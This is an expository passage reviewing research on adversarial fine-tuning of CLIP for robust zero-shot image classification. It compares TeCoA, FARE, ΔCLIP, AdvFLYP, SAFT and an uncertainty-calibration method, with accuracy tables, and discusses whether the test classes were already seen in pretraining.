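*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) considers transformers that learn a new task from clean examples in their input, without changing their weights. It shows theoretically that, after adversarial pretraining, a deep enough linear transformer approaches the lowest possible error under attack on tasks it has never met. Standard pretraining can't achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. But this is a simple setting in which all the tasks come from one family of Gaussian mixtures, so the new tasks have the same general structure as the old ones.

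### How CLIP draws boundaries from text

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can classify images into new classes given only the class names. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the web to make each image's vector closer in direction to its own text's vector than to those of other texts.

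To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck". If $v(x)$ is the picture's vector and $t_k$ the sentence's vector, both scaled to length 1, the prediction is

$$f(x)=\arg\max_k\,\langle v(x),t_k\rangle.$$

The text fixes a flat boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ in the vector space, where $\langle v(x),t_a-t_b\rangle=0$, and the image encoder determines which pictures fall on each side. In zero-shot classification, adding "truck" to the list of classes reassigns part of this space from the existing classes to "truck" without any new training images.

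CLIP is accurate in this setting but not robust. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small CLIP model labelled 62.0% of unaltered images correctly across 14 datasets. Under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, its accuracy fell to 0.05% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 1/255.

The usual defence fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images and leaves the text encoder unchanged. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as minimizing the adversarial training loss averaged over classification tasks that the defender doesn't know in advance. In practice, researchers train on one dataset, often ImageNet, and test on others.

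Two methods serve as the standard comparisons. TeCoA attacks an image to reduce its match with the correct class name, then trains the encoder to restore that match. FARE uses no labels. It keeps the vector of the attacked image close to the vector that the original CLIP gave the clean image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)}\|v_\theta(x')-v_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\|_2^2\Big],$$

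where these vectors are not rescaled. FARE thus constrains the features directly, while TeCoA constrains only how they compare with the names of the training classes.

### Robustness that stays close to ImageNet

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested TeCoA and FARE models fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also trained their own model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start of pretraining, using a web collection called DataComp-1B. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under attack at 4/255:

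| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean only | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| Pet breeds | 93.2% | 76.1% / 55.2% | 87.1% / 50.8% | 92.1% / 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 38.4% / 12.4% | 58.0% / 12.2% | 77.0% / 66.8% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
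| Satellite images | 62.6% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

TeCoA almost preserved CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet but halved it on flowers and cars. Its robustness also carried over unevenly: accuracy under attack was 73% of clean accuracy on pets but only 22% on cars. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds and only a few broad types of car, so robustness seems to carry over best to classes that resemble the training classes.

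Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, because ImageNet is much less varied than CLIP's original training data. Xing and colleagues found a clearer sign of this with PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that also keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original CLIP. After adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, the model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose from 59.8% to 61.7%, but its accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, fell from 33.3% to 21.5%.

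ΔCLIP avoids most of these losses. Averaged over nine datasets other than ImageNet and its variants, its accuracy under attack was 56%, compared with 23% for TeCoA and 24% for FARE. But ΔCLIP also uses a larger network and higher-resolution images, and the last stage of its training uses a radius of 8/255. It trained on about 5.8 billion image samples, counting repeats. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from more varied data.

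### The ball constraint and the training data

Xing and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on a million image–text pairs from the web and keeps the matching task used in pretraining. It attacks a batch of images together to disrupt their matches with their texts, then trains the image encoder to restore them. The full version also penalizes changes in the model's outputs and image vectors. These are accuracies under AutoAttack at 1/255, using the same small CLIP model throughout:

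| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet | Average of 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with class names (PMG-AFT) | 37.2% | 33.9% |
| ImageNet with generated captions | 34.3% | 36.9% |
| Web images with their texts (AdvFLYP) | 29.5% | 37.7% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, robustness falls on ImageNet and rises on the other datasets. Replacing class names with captions raised robustness on the other datasets by three points without new images, and replacing captioned ImageNet with web data raised it by less than one more point. Richer text therefore seems to matter more here than more varied images, although the caption experiment also changed the training task and added a penalty. The change of task alone doesn't explain the gain, because matching images with ImageNet class names gave 31.2%, below TeCoA's 32.2%.

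The amount of training data also matters. The full version of AdvFLYP reached only 31.8% on the 14 datasets when trained on 100,000 web pairs instead of a million. Even the model trained on a million pairs averaged only about 6% over three attacks at the larger radius of 4/255.

The ball constraint still makes these models robust, since the original CLIP had seen 400 million varied pairs and withstood almost no attacks. The data and text determine how widely that robustness carries over. The ball constraint improved clean accuracy on new datasets in the ImageNet experiments of Salman and colleagues, but in these CLIP experiments it reduced clean accuracy from 62.0% for the original model to 55.8% for AdvFLYP. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 ImageNet images lowered it only to 60.5%, so most of the drop from adversarial fine-tuning probably comes from the attacks rather than from ImageNet itself.

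Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, also found that captions help. Their method combines FARE's loss with a loss for matching images to detailed captions. When they replaced class names with captions for the same ImageNet pictures, accuracy under attack at 4/255 fell from 26.9% to 19.6% on ImageNet but rose from 23.3% to 25.8% across 16 other datasets. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions reduced accuracy under attack on those 16 datasets to 24.3%. Words for colour, shape and size may help because they also apply to objects outside the training classes.

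A two-class dataset of tissue slides distorts these averages. FARE's accuracy on it was 48.0% both with and without an attack, which a model could score by always giving the same answer. On a larger CLIP model, FARE averaged 25.5% under attack, compared with 24.7% for the caption method. Without the tissue slides, the caption method leads by 24.3% to 23.5%.

Using several descriptions per class can also produce better attacks for training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attacked images of six kinds of animal to make them match a standard sentence less well. This always worked, but only 65% of the attacked images also became a worse match for a set of more detailed descriptions. Their method, SAFT, instead attacks the average match with five descriptions. After fine-tuning on a reduced version of ImageNet, it averaged 35.4% accuracy on 15 other datasets under a gradient attack at 1/255, compared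 with 31.5% for the best earlier method. Under AutoAttack the scores were 30.1% and 28.9%, so most of the gain depends on the choice of attack.

### Confidence under attack

An attack can make CLIP both wrong and more confident. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that CLIP's uncertainty was often lower on attacked images than on the clean originals. A system that rejects uncertain predictions could therefore accept an attacked image more readily than an unaltered one.

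Part of the problem is that class probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 with two class names, and another has 0.20 and 0.15. CLIP gives both images the same probabilities, although the second matches both names less well. Lu and colleagues keep this information by turning each similarity into an amount of evidence,

$$\alpha_k(x)=\exp\left(\frac{\langle v(x),t_k\rangle+1}{0.07}\right).$$

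The first image then has about 4.2 times as much evidence for each class as the second. The training requires the evidence for an attacked image to resemble that for the clean image, both in total and in how it divides between classes.

Across 16 datasets, this method reached 54.2% clean accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the comparable method that did best under AutoAttack. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly the same, at 30.6% and 30.5% respectively. The method also made confidence a better guide to accuracy under stronger attacks. The experiments tested whether uncertainty reveals wrong labels, which is different from detecting images that fit none of the names.

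### Classes that CLIP had probably seen

A serious limitation of all the zero-shot results is that classes missing from the fine-tuning data were probably present in CLIP's pretraining. In tests by Xing and colleagues, the original model could already label 85% of CIFAR-10 images and 87% of pet breeds, which would be hard to explain if its pretraining data had contained no such images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet therefore tests whether robustness spreads to concepts the model has already learned. The evidence is weaker still for ΔCLIP, because its web images almost certainly included many cars, and the training attacked those images too. Its 88.0% accuracy on car models under attack may have little to do with unseen classes.

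Yang and colleagues removed a class from training altogether, which is a stricter test of how a network treats unfamiliar content, but they did not give the class a name of its own. None of the CLIP experiments here ran the equivalent test, which would mean removing pictures of trucks and texts about them before pretraining, then supplying the word "truck" or a description of one afterwards.

Satellite images come closer to unfamiliar content because they look very different from most web photographs, and several of the newer methods do worst on them. ΔCLIP's accuracy on them under attack was 5.0%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The method of Lu and colleagues reached 2.3% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 11.4% for TeCoA, and it also did worse than TeCoA on the tissue slides. Lu and colleagues say this is because these images differ from CLIP's pretraining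 data, which makes the relations between classes that their method tries to preserve less reliable.
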